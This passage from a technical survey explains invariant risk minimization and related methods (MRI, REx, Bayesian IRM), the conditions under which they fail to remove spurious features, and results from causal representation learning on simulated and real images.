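The reason for the change is that IRMv1 checks each environment separately and never compares them directly. A predictor passes if rescaling its output would not improve it in any environment. The bad predictor in the two-pixel example passes this test, but MRI rejects it because the average of its output times the label is 0.27 in one environment and 1.73 in the other. More generally, for a predictor αc + βs, this average is α + 2β in the first environment and α + 6β in the second. These are equal only if β is zero, so two environments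 are enough to remove the spurious feature.

Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear problems, MRI removes all the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough. MRI's condition is also a simple linear equation in the weights, which makes it easier to optimize. However, MRI requires the distributions of the label and the core features to be the same in every environment. If the variance of the core feature c rises from 1 to 4 in the second environment, the average of c times y also rises from 1 to 4, and MRI rejects c.

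On Colored MNIST, MRI's advantage over IRM depended on how the researchers enforced the condition. With an ordinary penalty, IRM reached 23% accuracy on the test environment and MRI reached 63%. With the augmented Lagrangian method, which uses a running total of past violations to adjust how strongly it enforces the condition, IRM reached 66% and MRI 65%. MRI's higher accuracy under the ordinary penalty was therefore mostly due to its being easier to train. MRI had a lower test loss with both methods, which suggests that it relied less on colour. Neither improved much on ERM in two collections of real photographs.

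### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps the basic idea but tries to make the penalty harder to satisfy by accident. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that a low training loss forces the IRMv1 penalty to be low too. A large network that fits the training data using a spurious feature can therefore look invariant.

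One method applies the REx idea to the penalty instead of the loss. It computes the slope for each image, squares it, averages the squares within each environment, and penalizes both the total and the variance of these averages across environments. With ResNet-18, a standard image network, the variance version raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%, compared with 30.9% for ERM. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it got 75.9%, slightly below ERM's 76.7%.

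Because the new penalty squares the slopes before averaging them, it pushes even a perfectly stable classifier towards weaker outputs. In the cow example, the shape classifier's slopes average zero in each country, but the slopes for individual photographs are not zero, because shape is wrong a quarter of the time, and their squares average 0.23.

It also can't make up for environments that barely differ. As Yoshida and Slavakis made the two training environments more alike in simulations with five core and five spurious variables, IRMv1's error on the core weights rose from 0.49 to 1.42. The version based on the worst combination of environments did better, but its error still rose from 0.22 to 1.01.

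A stronger penalty isn't always better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested IRM on text, with actors' names as the spurious feature. Raising the penalty weight λ from 10 to 100 reduced a measure of reliance on the names from 0.146 to 0.049, but out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4%. For texts with a positive label, the strongest penalty reversed the effect of the names instead of removing it.

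*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents a method that learns which kind of invariance to impose along with the features. It starts from three conditions that Wang and Veitch matched to different causal structures: the label is stable given the features, the features are stable given the label, or the features are stable overall. During training, the method measures how badly the representation violates each condition and puts the most weight on the one it violates least, so nobody has to know the causal structure in advance.

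On a smaller Colored MNIST with 5,000 images per training environment, the method reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. In 92% of runs, it chose the condition that features be stable given the label. But its accuracy is still below the 50% that guessing would give, even though Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight using test accuracy. Another method that always imposed the same condition reached only 10.3%, so knowing the right condition is not enough to make a network learn the right feature. On PACS, the chosen condition changed with the style of picture left out for testing, and statistical tests rejected all three conditions in every case.

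## When does invariant risk minimization fail?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can choose a predictor that uses spurious features even with unlimited data, because a few environments may not be enough to identify those features. Its practical version, IRMv1, can also fail where exact IRM would succeed. A large network can satisfy the invariance condition without learning any stable features.

### Too few environments

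Rosenfeld and colleagues study a simple model of how images arise. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Each label produces core features centred on y·μ_c and spurious features centred on y·μₑ, with Gaussian noise in both. Only μₑ and the variance of the spurious features' noise change between environments. A fixed function then mixes all the features into an image without losing information.

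If that function is linear, the result depends on whether the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of spurious features, dₑ. If it does, any useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM condition ignores the spurious features, apart from rare coincidences. If it does not, and the centres μₑ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the condition, uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on core features alone, so IRM selects the wrong predictor.

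This happens because a weighted sum of spurious features can have a stable relation to the label even when no single feature does. For example, the greenness and brightness of the background could be two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1. The table gives their average values for cows. Camels have the same values with the signs reversed.

| | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
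| Training country 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training country 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New country | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The sum has the same relation to the label in both training countries, so it satisfies the IRM condition. It also classifies 98% of the training animals correctly, while a core feature with an average of 1 and the same noise classifies 84% correctly. A classifier that uses both gets 99% right, so IRM selects it. In the new country, that classifier gets 7% right.

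A third training country would rule out the sum unless its averages also added up to 3. Rosenfeld and colleagues find that a predictor based only on spurious features can continue to outperform one based on the core features until the number of environments is on the order of the number of spurious features minus the number of core ones.

Their threshold is much lower than the one Arjovsky and colleagues proved, because it depends on the number of spurious features rather than pixels. With 100 spurious features, it requires 101 environments, compared with the roughly 152,000 calculated earlier for a colour photograph and a representation of 100 features. But few image collections cover even 101 environments, such as different countries or hospitals.

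Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) give some experimental support for the threshold in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. They built three small linear problems, each with a plain and a scrambled version. The problems had five core features, five spurious ones and three environments of 10,000 examples. To test a predictor, they shuffled the spurious features between examples so that only the core features could help.

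In one problem, the spurious features separate the classes more widely than the core features do, but in a different direction in each environment. With three environments, IRMv1 was wrong 48% or 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It came close to the best possible result with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features.

This threshold does not hold for every problem, however. In a regression problem whose inputs included both causes and effects of the target, IRMv1 did well with only three environments. Its squared error in the first environment was 0.20, compared with 1.62 for ordinary training (ERM) and 0.05 for a model that could not benefit from the spurious features. Aubin and colleagues also chose each method's settings using held-out data in which the spurious features still predicted the label. This favours settings that use those features,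 so the failures may partly reflect poor tuning.

Kamath and colleagues prove a more positive result for exact IRM. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, the environments differ in a parameter such as the strength of a colour cue, and all the probabilities are analytic functions of that parameter (a stronger condition than smoothness). Then almost any two environments are enough to identify every representation that is invariant across the whole family of environments.

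The two results are compatible. The bad predictor in the cow example works by adjusting the weights of a sum until it fits the training countries. With finitely many inputs, by contrast, there are only finitely many ways to group them, and a grouping that isn't truly invariant is unlikely to look invariant in both environments by chance. Digital photographs also have finitely many possible values, but they can be grouped in so many ways that some groupings that aren't invariant will probably come close enough to pass a test on real data.

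### A predictor that changes outside the training data

More environments are not necessarily enough when the mixing function is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. Around the centres of each training environment's spurious features, draw balls large enough to contain nearly all the training examples.
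2. Inside the balls, pass only the core features to the classifier.
3. Outside them, pass on all the features, with the weights that ERM would give them.

With 100 spurious features, noise of variance 1 and balls with a radius of about 14, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore tiny, and the predictor's training loss may even be slightly lower than the ideal predictor's, because ERM does better on the few examples outside. In a new environment far from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the spurious correlations there are reversed strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies at least about 97.5% of examples.

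The same construction also makes related methods fail, including REx, which equalizes losses between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that these methods need training environments that roughly cover the range of possible environments, in which case ERM should do just as well.

That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. It shows that a bad predictor can score about as well as a good one, but not that training would find the bad one. In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues object that the constructed function jumps at the edge of the balls, and that its resemblance to a real neural network is hard to verify. Kamath and colleagues note that the example relies on environments that barely overlap.

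Colored MNIST, the digit task described earlier, differs in that every combination of digit and colour appears in both training environments. The test images therefore contain no unfamiliar combinations, even though the correlation is reversed. IRM did much better than ERM on this task.

### A penalty that misses

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the network's outputs would reduce the loss, a weaker condition than that of exact IRM. Kamath and colleagues show that this difference matters even in a problem with two binary features.

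A simplified version of Colored MNIST has two features, shape and colour, and a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Shape gives the wrong label with probability α, and colour with probability β. Each environment is a pair (α, β). The model is trained on (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) with unlimited data and tested on (0.1, 0.9), where colour is usually wrong.

The table gives each method's output when shape is +1 (the signs reverse when it is −1), followed by the loss, which is half the squared error. "Linear IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as the penalty weight λ goes to infinity.

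| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three methods give the same yes-or-no predictions because shape always determines the sign of the output. These predictions are right 90% of the time in every environment, including the test environment. The methods differ in confidence. Exact IRM ignores colour, while linear IRM relies on it more than ERM does and has the highest test loss.

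Linear IRM passes its own test because two errors cancel. In the first environment, when shape is +1 and colour agrees, the average label is 0.946, so an output of 0.956 is slightly too high. When colour disagrees, the average label is 0.385, so an output of 0.294 is too low. Multiplying both outputs by the same number would improve one and worsen the other. These effects balance, so the slope of the loss with respect to that number is exactly zero.

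The errors cancel in the second environment too, where the average labels are 0.929 and 0.5. Exact IRM would reject this predictor because the average label for an output of 0.294 differs between the two environments.

Kamath and colleagues show that adding environments does not fix this. Linear IRM chooses the same predictor however many are added, as long as shape is equally reliable in all of them and β stays below 0.28. Increasing λ makes IRMv1 rely more on colour, because it moves IRMv1 from the ERM solution towards the linear IRM solution. Linear IRM does find the right predictor with the error rates of the original Colored MNIST, but that success doesn't show that the approximation is safe in general.

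The effect was milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks with 100 random settings on a Colored MNIST, using error rates at which the theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM. The two methods had about the same test loss. For either method, the network with the best training score did about as badly as always outputting zero. The failure of IRMv1 was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-feature problem.

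Limited data makes it harder to set λ. In a finite sample, even a stable feature's relation to the label varies slightly between environments. Kamath and colleagues simulate this by changing shape's error rate from 0.25 everywhere to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 in three environments, and they make similarly small changes for colour. No useful predictor then satisfies the linear condition exactly, so linear IRM always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates these small differences, but there is no principled way to find the right value without data from the test environment.

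Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example from the same paper, each of two features gives an invariant predictor on its own, but the two together do not. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss between about 0.455 and 0.50, and IRM selects it if the training environments all come from the lower end of that range. The harm in this example is small, since the second predictor's loss is never more than about 0.03 above the first's.

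### Networks that memorize their training data

A network that fits its training data closely makes the IRMv1 penalty small. Lin and colleagues prove that exact IRM has the same weakness. Any model with zero loss in every training environment is a solution, whatever features it uses, because no classifier could achieve a lower loss.

Researchers trained networks on Colored MNIST with ERM and measured the IRM penalty without including it in the training objective. The penalty rose at first, as the networks learned to use colour, and then fell towards zero as they memorized the training images. By then, changing the colour could still change the answer for 60% to 70% of the test images. The penalty vanished faster in larger networks and with fewer training images. When the researchers trained networks with IRMv1, REx and a related method, the penalties again went to zero, but 20% to 40% of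 answers still depended on colour.

The number of training images therefore makes a large difference. These are their test accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| REx | 69.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| Trained without the colour cue | 72.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

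With 10,000 images, the IRMv1 network got 86% of the training labels right, so it had memorized some of them. Network size matters too. Making the hidden layers 16 times wider, with the same number of images, reduced REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%.

Standard ways to prevent memorization helped only partly. Making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 36% to 50%, and adding early stopping raised it to 51%. An even stronger penalty kept the network from learning much.

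Lin and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian IRM, replaces the single last layer with a probability distribution over possible last layers. It estimates one distribution from the pooled data and another from each environment's data, and penalizes the representation if an environment's distribution predicts that environment's labels better than the pooled one does. With little data, these distributions stay broad, so the penalty depends less on one classifier that happens to fit perfectly.

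Bayesian IRM nearly closes the gap on Colored MNIST, but not on a harder task where each image combines a small photograph of an object with a digit, the spurious cue. On that task, it reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for IRMv1 and 83.7% for a network trained without the cue. Memorization therefore explains only part of the failure there.

Aubin and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even with a linear model. In their version of the cow and camel problem, the core features determine the label completely, but their values are about a hundredth the size of the background features' values. With ten features and 30,000 examples, a linear model trained with IRMv1 was wrong 42% to 50% of the time, and one trained with ERM was wrong 40% to 47% of the time. Using the core features well requires very large weights, which gradient descent reaches slowly. Adding environments did not make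 IRMv1 better than ERM.

### Separate regions for separate environments

The exact IRM condition requires each feature value to have the same average label in every environment where it occurs. A value that occurs in only one environment meets this condition automatically. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that networks can therefore satisfy the condition by mapping each environment to its own region of feature space.

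In the extreme case, the only feature is the environment itself. Suppose 90% of the pictures from one country show cows and 90% from another show camels. A network that recognizes the country from the scenery can label every picture from the first "cow" and every picture from the second "camel", and it will be right 90% of the time. Within each country, no other classifier based on that feature does better, so the network satisfies the IRM condition. In a third country, its answer will depend on which of the first two the scenery resembles.

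Guo and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST to test this. Label 1 makes up 90% of the images in the first training environment and 10% in the second. Images with label 1 are mostly green in the first and mostly blue in the second, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both. A parameter ρ sets how often these colours appear. When ρ is 0.9, colour alone identifies the environment about 88% of the time. The original Colored MNIST doesn't reveal the problem because half the images in each environment are red and half are green, so colour alone gives no information about the environment.

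The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The last method combines IRM with a penalty that gives each class's features the same distribution in every environment, so that the network can't separate the environments.

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Greyscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| IRM with matching within classes | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |

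Matching within classes helped a lot at first but not at all when ρ was 0.9. Used without IRM, matching left accuracy at about 30% or below, so the two penalties have different effects. Giving the classes equal weight within each environment did not help either.

Guo and colleagues report flipping a quarter of the labels at random, so each digit should have label 1 either 75% or 25% of the time. No environment could then have more than 75% of its images labelled 1 unless the researchers resampled the images by label afterwards. Starting from balanced data, that resampling would give the digits 0 to 4 the label 1 about 96% of the time in the first environment and 25% in the second. The digit's relation to the label would then differ between environments, so IRM would penalize relying on it. This could lower IRM's accuracy at every value of ρ, but it doesn't explain why the accuracy falls as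 ρ rises.

### Enough information, but too slow to find

Even when the data contain enough information to identify the core features, finding them may take too long. Gu and colleagues showed this for choosing a subset of given features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for learning a combination of features from samples, assuming an unproved hypothesis.

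The assumption is that there is a family of problems in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few of many features. In this family, an exhaustive search can find the combination from a reasonable number of samples, but no method can find it, even approximately, in polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the problem's size).

Zhou and colleagues turn such a problem into one with several environments by drawing separate samples for each environment and adding one spurious feature. This feature equals the label times a strength that depends on the environment, plus noise. The hidden combination is now the core feature. An exhaustive search can still find it, but a polynomial-time method that found it would contradict the hypothesis. The proof needs only two environments.

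The theorem depends heavily on the hypothesis. The planted clique problem (finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network) makes the hypothesis plausible, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it follows from any established result. The environments in their construction differ only in the added feature, so comparing them doesn't help find the hidden combination. The theorem therefore shows that having several environments need not make a hard search easier. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that photographs pose this kind of hard search, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

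In simulations with 20 features, four of them core, searching all 4,845 possible sets of four required up to 27 times fewer samples than faster methods to reach the same accuracy. In some easier cases, such as the one Gu and colleagues found, a researcher can test the features one at a time.

### How different the environments are

Three very different environments may be more useful than two hundred nearly identical ones. Zhou and colleagues measure this diversity with a number γ, which is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, among examples with the same core features. If the environments don't change the spurious features at all, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the core features.

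For a linear model with normally distributed variables, the number of samples needed in each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E·γ²),

where d is the total number of feature dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and E the number of environments. Halving γ means four times as many samples per environment, while halving the number of environments means only twice as many.

This formula requires every spurious dimension to vary. The condition that guarantees this needs at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, which matches the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

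In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also looked for the effect in three image datasets, measuring worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO is a method that uses group labels.

| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 54 | 76 |
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 61 | 84 |
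| CelebA | ERM | 76 | 89 |
| CelebA | IRM | 82 | 90 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 85 | 91 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68 | 84 |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74 | 86 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 79 | 87 |

The results for CelebA and Waterbirds are weak evidence about diversity. "High diversity" in those experiments means lowering the spurious correlation shared by the environments from 0.9 to zero. Any method should improve when the spurious cue stops predicting the label, and ERM, which never compares environments, gained more than IRM on both datasets.

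The low-diversity result for Colored MNIST is also odd. γ is zero there, so comparing environments should reveal nothing about colour, yet IRM beat ERM by seven points. Some of IRM's advantage must come from another effect of the penalty or from chance differences between samples.

The Colored MNIST figures are not comparable with those from 2019, because the new protocol is much easier and colour reduces accuracy far less. With 2,000 training images and γ at 0.4, out-of-distribution accuracy was 90% for ERM, 91% for IRM and 93% for a network trained on greyscale images. Under the 2019 protocol, no rule based on shape could exceed 75%, and ERM reached 17%.

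Zhou and colleagues suggest checking diversity before using IRM. A researcher trains an ordinary network, measures how strongly each feature correlates with the label in each environment, and subtracts each feature's lowest correlation from its highest. The median difference was 0.45 for the diverse version of Colored MNIST and 0.12 for the version with γ at zero. Since the median was above zero even in the second version, a small value may be only noise.

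Experiments on text provide the clearest evidence that IRM can work when the environments differ in the right way. In its main experiments, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* added a cue to book reviews, news articles and film plots, or selected texts so that an existing feature became a cue. It used three mechanisms: the label determined the cue, a hidden factor influenced both, or the selection of examples linked them. In the first and third, the cue agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment.

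IRM did better than ERM out of distribution in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, its accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's. IRM generally did better as the gap between the two environments widened, though a small gap was often enough to help.

The researchers also used real biographies to predict which of two professions a person had, with gender as the spurious feature. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the pattern in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM, but the gain varied widely between pairs. IRM reached only 47% for attorneys and paralegals, and its 6.6-point advantage for DJs and paralegals was smaller than the variation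 between runs.

These experiments avoid several of the failures above. They have one main cue, so two environments meet the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The researchers also kept a pretrained language network fixed and trained only a linear layer on its 768 features, which leaves little capacity to memorize the tens of thousands of texts in the main experiments. They did not test whether the gains would remain if the whole network were trained.

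The choice of environments probably matters at least as much. Dranker and colleagues found that IRM helped little when the environments were naturally occurring genres of text, but helped more when they built environments that differed in a known bias. A researcher has to know the bias in advance to build such environments.

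## Can meaningful variables be recovered from pixels first?

IRM learns the features and the invariance together, so a failure in one can hide a failure in the other. The alternative is to first recover variables that represent things in the scene, then apply a test such as ICP to those variables instead of the pixels.

### Grouping images by their effects

Chalupka and colleagues proposed an early definition of such a variable. They look for the visual cause of a behaviour, such as a person answering "cow" when shown a photograph. Two images belong to the same group if showing either would make the behaviour equally likely, and the visual cause is the variable that records an image's group. It is a function of the whole image, not a subset of its pixels.

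Showing someone an image is different from finding it in a dataset. In the earlier example with black bars, a horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. The full example also has a hidden factor that puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose the behaviour has a base rate of 10%, a horizontal bar adds 30 percentage points, and the hidden factor adds 50 and is present half the time (these numbers are invented).

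| Image contains | Behaviour when the image occurs naturally | Behaviour when someone inserts the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bar | 10% | 35% |
| Horizontal bar | 40% | 65% |
| Vertical bar | 60% | 35% |
| Both | 90% | 65% |

Inserting an image does not change the hidden factor, so a vertical bar that an experimenter draws has no effect. The vertical bar is therefore a spurious feature, and the horizontal bar is the visual cause. The images fall into four groups when observed, but only two when manipulated.

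Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from rare coincidences, the groups found by manipulation are unions of the groups found by observation. A researcher can therefore run one experiment per observational group, four in this case, instead of one for every possible image. Such a coincidence would occur if the hidden factor added 30 points instead of 50. The behaviour would then occur with 40% of images that have only a horizontal bar and 40% of images that have only a vertical bar, even though inserting the two bars has different effects.

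The researchers tested the idea on simulated bar images with a little random noise. A small network learned the effect of each image, and a second procedure then changed images as little as possible to switch that effect. After each round, they checked the altered images against the true rule and added them to the training data. Almost 40% of the changes failed in the first round and about 6% in the twentieth. By then the procedure added or removed horizontal bars and left the vertical ones unchanged.

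This approach works for labels that people assign by looking at pictures, because a researcher can show them edited pictures. If the label comes from a biopsy, no edit to an X-ray changes the result, so every X-ray falls into the same group. The algorithm also needs the probability of the behaviour for each training image, which is hard to estimate when each photograph occurs only once.

### What it means to identify a latent variable

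Most research on causality assumes the variables are given. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) made finding them a separate research programme. Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent variables behind raw data such as pixels, and the causal relations between them.

The usual model has latent variables z₁ to zₙ, such as an animal's shape, its position and the background. A causal graph connects them, and a function g turns them into an image:

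x = g(z₁, ..., zₙ)

This g is called the mixing function. The learner sees only x and has to work out both g and the latent variables.

The latent variables are identifiable if any two models that produce the same distribution of data also have the same latent variables, apart from differences that don't matter, such as names and scales. Some of these differences always remain. For example, one model of a row of dominoes may number them from the front and record whether each is standing, while another numbers them from the back and records whether each has fallen.

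Independent photographs are not enough to identify the variables. If c and s are this time independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then so are the rescaled pixels p₁/√2 and p₂/√2, where p₁ = c + s and p₂ = c − s as before. A learner who knows that two such variables produced the images can't tell whether they were c and s or the rescaled pixels, however many images there are, because both explanations predict the same data.

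Extra data can settle the question. If two images differ only in s, p₁ rises by as much as p₂ falls, so the average of the two pixels stays the same. Two environments that differ only in the variance of s provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Each pixel's variance changes between the environments, and the average of the pixels is, up to scale, the only weighted sum whose variance stays the same.

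### Images before and after a change

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, prove that pairs of images can be enough to recover the latent variables, even when nobody records what changed. The first image shows a system in its ordinary state. An intervention then sets at most one latent variable to a random new value, and the second image shows the result, with all other outside influences unchanged.

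Changing one variable may also change its effects, so the two images can differ in several ways. Pressing a button, for example, may turn on a light that turns on another light. Brehmer and colleagues give each latent variable its own noise term, which represents everything that affects it apart from its causes in the graph. They then describe the second image by the noise values that would have produced it without any intervention. Only the noise term of the variable that was set differs between the two images, so the other changes are treated as consequences of setting it.

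If two models give the same distribution of image pairs, they must agree on the latent variables and the causal graph, up to order and scale. The proof requires every variable to be a real number and to be intervened on in some pairs. Each intervention must cut the variable off from its usual causes, and g must be smooth and lose no information.

Learning the variables and an explicit causal graph together was difficult because each is hard to learn without the other, and training could get stuck on a wrong graph. The team therefore used a network that represents the causal relations without an explicit graph, and extracted one afterwards.

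The method was tested on two sets of simulated scenes. The first showed an object under a spotlight, and its three latent variables were the object's colour, the spotlight's colour and the spotlight's position. The second showed a robot arm pressing buttons on connected lights. A score of 1 means that each learned variable corresponds to a single true one. The method scored 0.99 on the first set and 0.97 on the second, while a similar method that assumed independent variables scored 0.82 and 0.34.

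These good results are limited to small systems with continuous variables. In separate tests on simple simulated data, recovery was reliable up to about ten variables and then got worse. The method also had trouble when a light could only be on or off rather than vary continuously in brightness, and "cow or camel" is also an either-or variable. The theorem also needs pairs of images that differ in one respect, and photographs of cows in different countries don't come in such pairs. A video of someone moving objects around would be closer to what it needs, and Brehmer and colleagues call their setting far from practical.

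### Invariance again

Researchers have proved many such theorems for different kinds of data. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 of them follow from one general result. In each case, the researcher knows that certain images share some property of a block of latent variables, and trains the network to preserve that property.

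| Data | What stays the same for the block |
|---|---|
| Two views of the same scene | Its exact values |
| Environments that differ by an intervention | Its distribution |
| Successive moments with interventions | Its distribution given the previous moment |
| Labelled data from several environments | The loss of the best predictor based on it |

The last row covers IRM and REx. The theorem's two main requirements are that the learned features keep all the information in the block and have the shared property. The features then contain nothing about the other latent variables, though they may still mix the variables inside the block.

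This is encouraging for image classification, because a classifier that should ignore the background needs only one block that holds all the core features and no spurious ones. It doesn't need a separate variable for each part of a cow, let alone the full causal graph.

But the theorem also assumes that the invariance breaks whenever a feature depends on anything outside the block. The earlier cow example violates this assumption, because the sum of greenness and brightness had the same relation to the label in both training countries. The theorems about latent variables, including this general one, therefore still need enough sufficiently different environments, just as the theorems about IRM do.

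Yao and colleagues also show that the changes between environments need not be real interventions. They simulated a chain in which z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes z₃, then replaced the values of z₂ but let z₃ keep responding to the old ones. A real intervention on z₂ would have affected z₃ too. The distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same, and a network trained to use this invariance recovered both variables fairly well. Predictions from the learned features explained 86% of the variance in z₁, 87% in z₃ and 7% in z₂. Finding out which variables cause which usually does require causal assumptions.

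Their example with real recordings comes from an ecology experiment on whether exposure to a chemical changes how ants groom. A classifier labels each video frame as grooming or not, and if its errors differ between treated and untreated ants, the estimated effect of the chemical is wrong. The team treated each video as an environment and added the V-REx penalty, which makes the losses more equal across videos. In one of two set-ups, ordinary training gave an average bias as large as the true effect, and a penalty weight of 100 reduced it to 20% of the effect. Larger weights eventually made the results worse. The experiment shows that an invariance penalty can help on real footage. It doesn't show that the network recovered the true latent variables, because nobody had measured them.

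### A test on real images with known variables

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the true latent variables are difficult to annotate in real datasets, so researchers mostly test methods for recovering them from pixels on simulated images. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers simulated scenes with up to 129 latent variables, compared with ten or fewer in most earlier collections.

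In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters between them. The latent variables are the five settings the researchers control: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. Each picture shows little more than a coloured disc of light, and a small neural network can imitate the pictures convincingly. The pictures contain enough information to recover all five settings, since an ordinary network trained on labelled pictures can do it.

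They tested one method from each of three families:

- A contrastive method by Buchholz and colleagues compares environments. It received 60,000 images from six environments, with interventions that shifted one setting at a time.
- A multiview method, from an earlier paper led by Yao, looks for what different measurements of the same moment have in common. It received the images along with readings from light and angle sensors.
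- CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues, uses sequences in which the learner knows which variable someone intervened on at each step.

The researchers chose the settings from distributions that fit each method's assumptions. They also ran each method on noise-free simulated images made from the same settings.

| Method and measure | Real images | Simulated images | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average correlation with the true variables | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1 |
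| Contrastive: wrong arrows in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS: match with the right variable (R²) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1 |
| CITRIS: strongest match with a wrong variable (R²) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulated images and failed on the real ones. The main difference is noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own errors, but the method assumes that the same settings always give exactly the same image. The method also has to detect small shifts in the latent variables, which noise makes harder.

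The multiview method recovered the three colours from the images and light sensors, although those sensors don't fully meet its assumptions. It did not recover the filter angles from the images and angle sensors, which is surprising because each sensor reading is nearly identical to the angle. The part of the network that processed the readings learned the angles correctly, but the part that processed the images did not.

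One possible reason is that the picture's brightness depends mainly on the difference between the two angles, and only reflections around the edge show where each filter is. A network trained with labels can learn to use those reflections, but one trained to extract shared information may not.

CITRIS failed on both kinds of images, so noise can't be the main reason it failed. The researchers did leave out the step of the original procedure that uses the true variables to choose the best model, because nobody would have those variables in practice. For both CITRIS and the multiview method, they could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped.

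The failures are unlikely to be due to careless use. Gamella and colleagues used the original code where they could, repeated earlier experiments to check it, got help from the developers of two of the methods and tried many configurations. But they tested only three methods. They also chose the causal relations between the settings, so the test covers only how the settings turn into images. A photograph of a cow in a field involves far more variables and a far more complicated g.

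### Intervening to find the arrows

A learner that can act on the scene gets better data than one that only watches. If two neighbouring dominoes usually fall together, pictures taken afterwards don't show which one knocked over the other, but a learner that can tip one can see whether the other falls.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, built a system that does this in simulated scenes:

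1. A network learns to read the state of each variable from an image, using training images labelled with the correct states.
2. The system sets each variable in turn to known values and uses the resulting images to correct the network's readings.
3. It finds which variables are related in ordinary images, and then intervenes on the variable with the most relations whose direction is still unknown.
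4. It uses the finished graph to predict the effects of new interventions.

In a controlled test with dominoes, interventions led to the correct graph in all three runs, with either 1,800 or 3,600 extra records. The same number of extra ordinary observations left the direction of six relations undetermined. Choosing the targets cleverly did not save records compared with intervening on each variable in turn, so the benefit came from the interventions themselves.

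The full system also recovered the correct graph in a physical domino simulation and in a task where a robot moves objects. It did much worse on other scenes, averaging nine graph errors on one involving a spring.

Accurate readings mattered less than one might expect in the domino test. Retraining the part of the network that reads the images gave a lower average reading error than the correction in step 2 (0.011 compared with 0.013), but its errors in predicting the effects of interventions were twice as large for familiar values and three times as large for more extreme ones.

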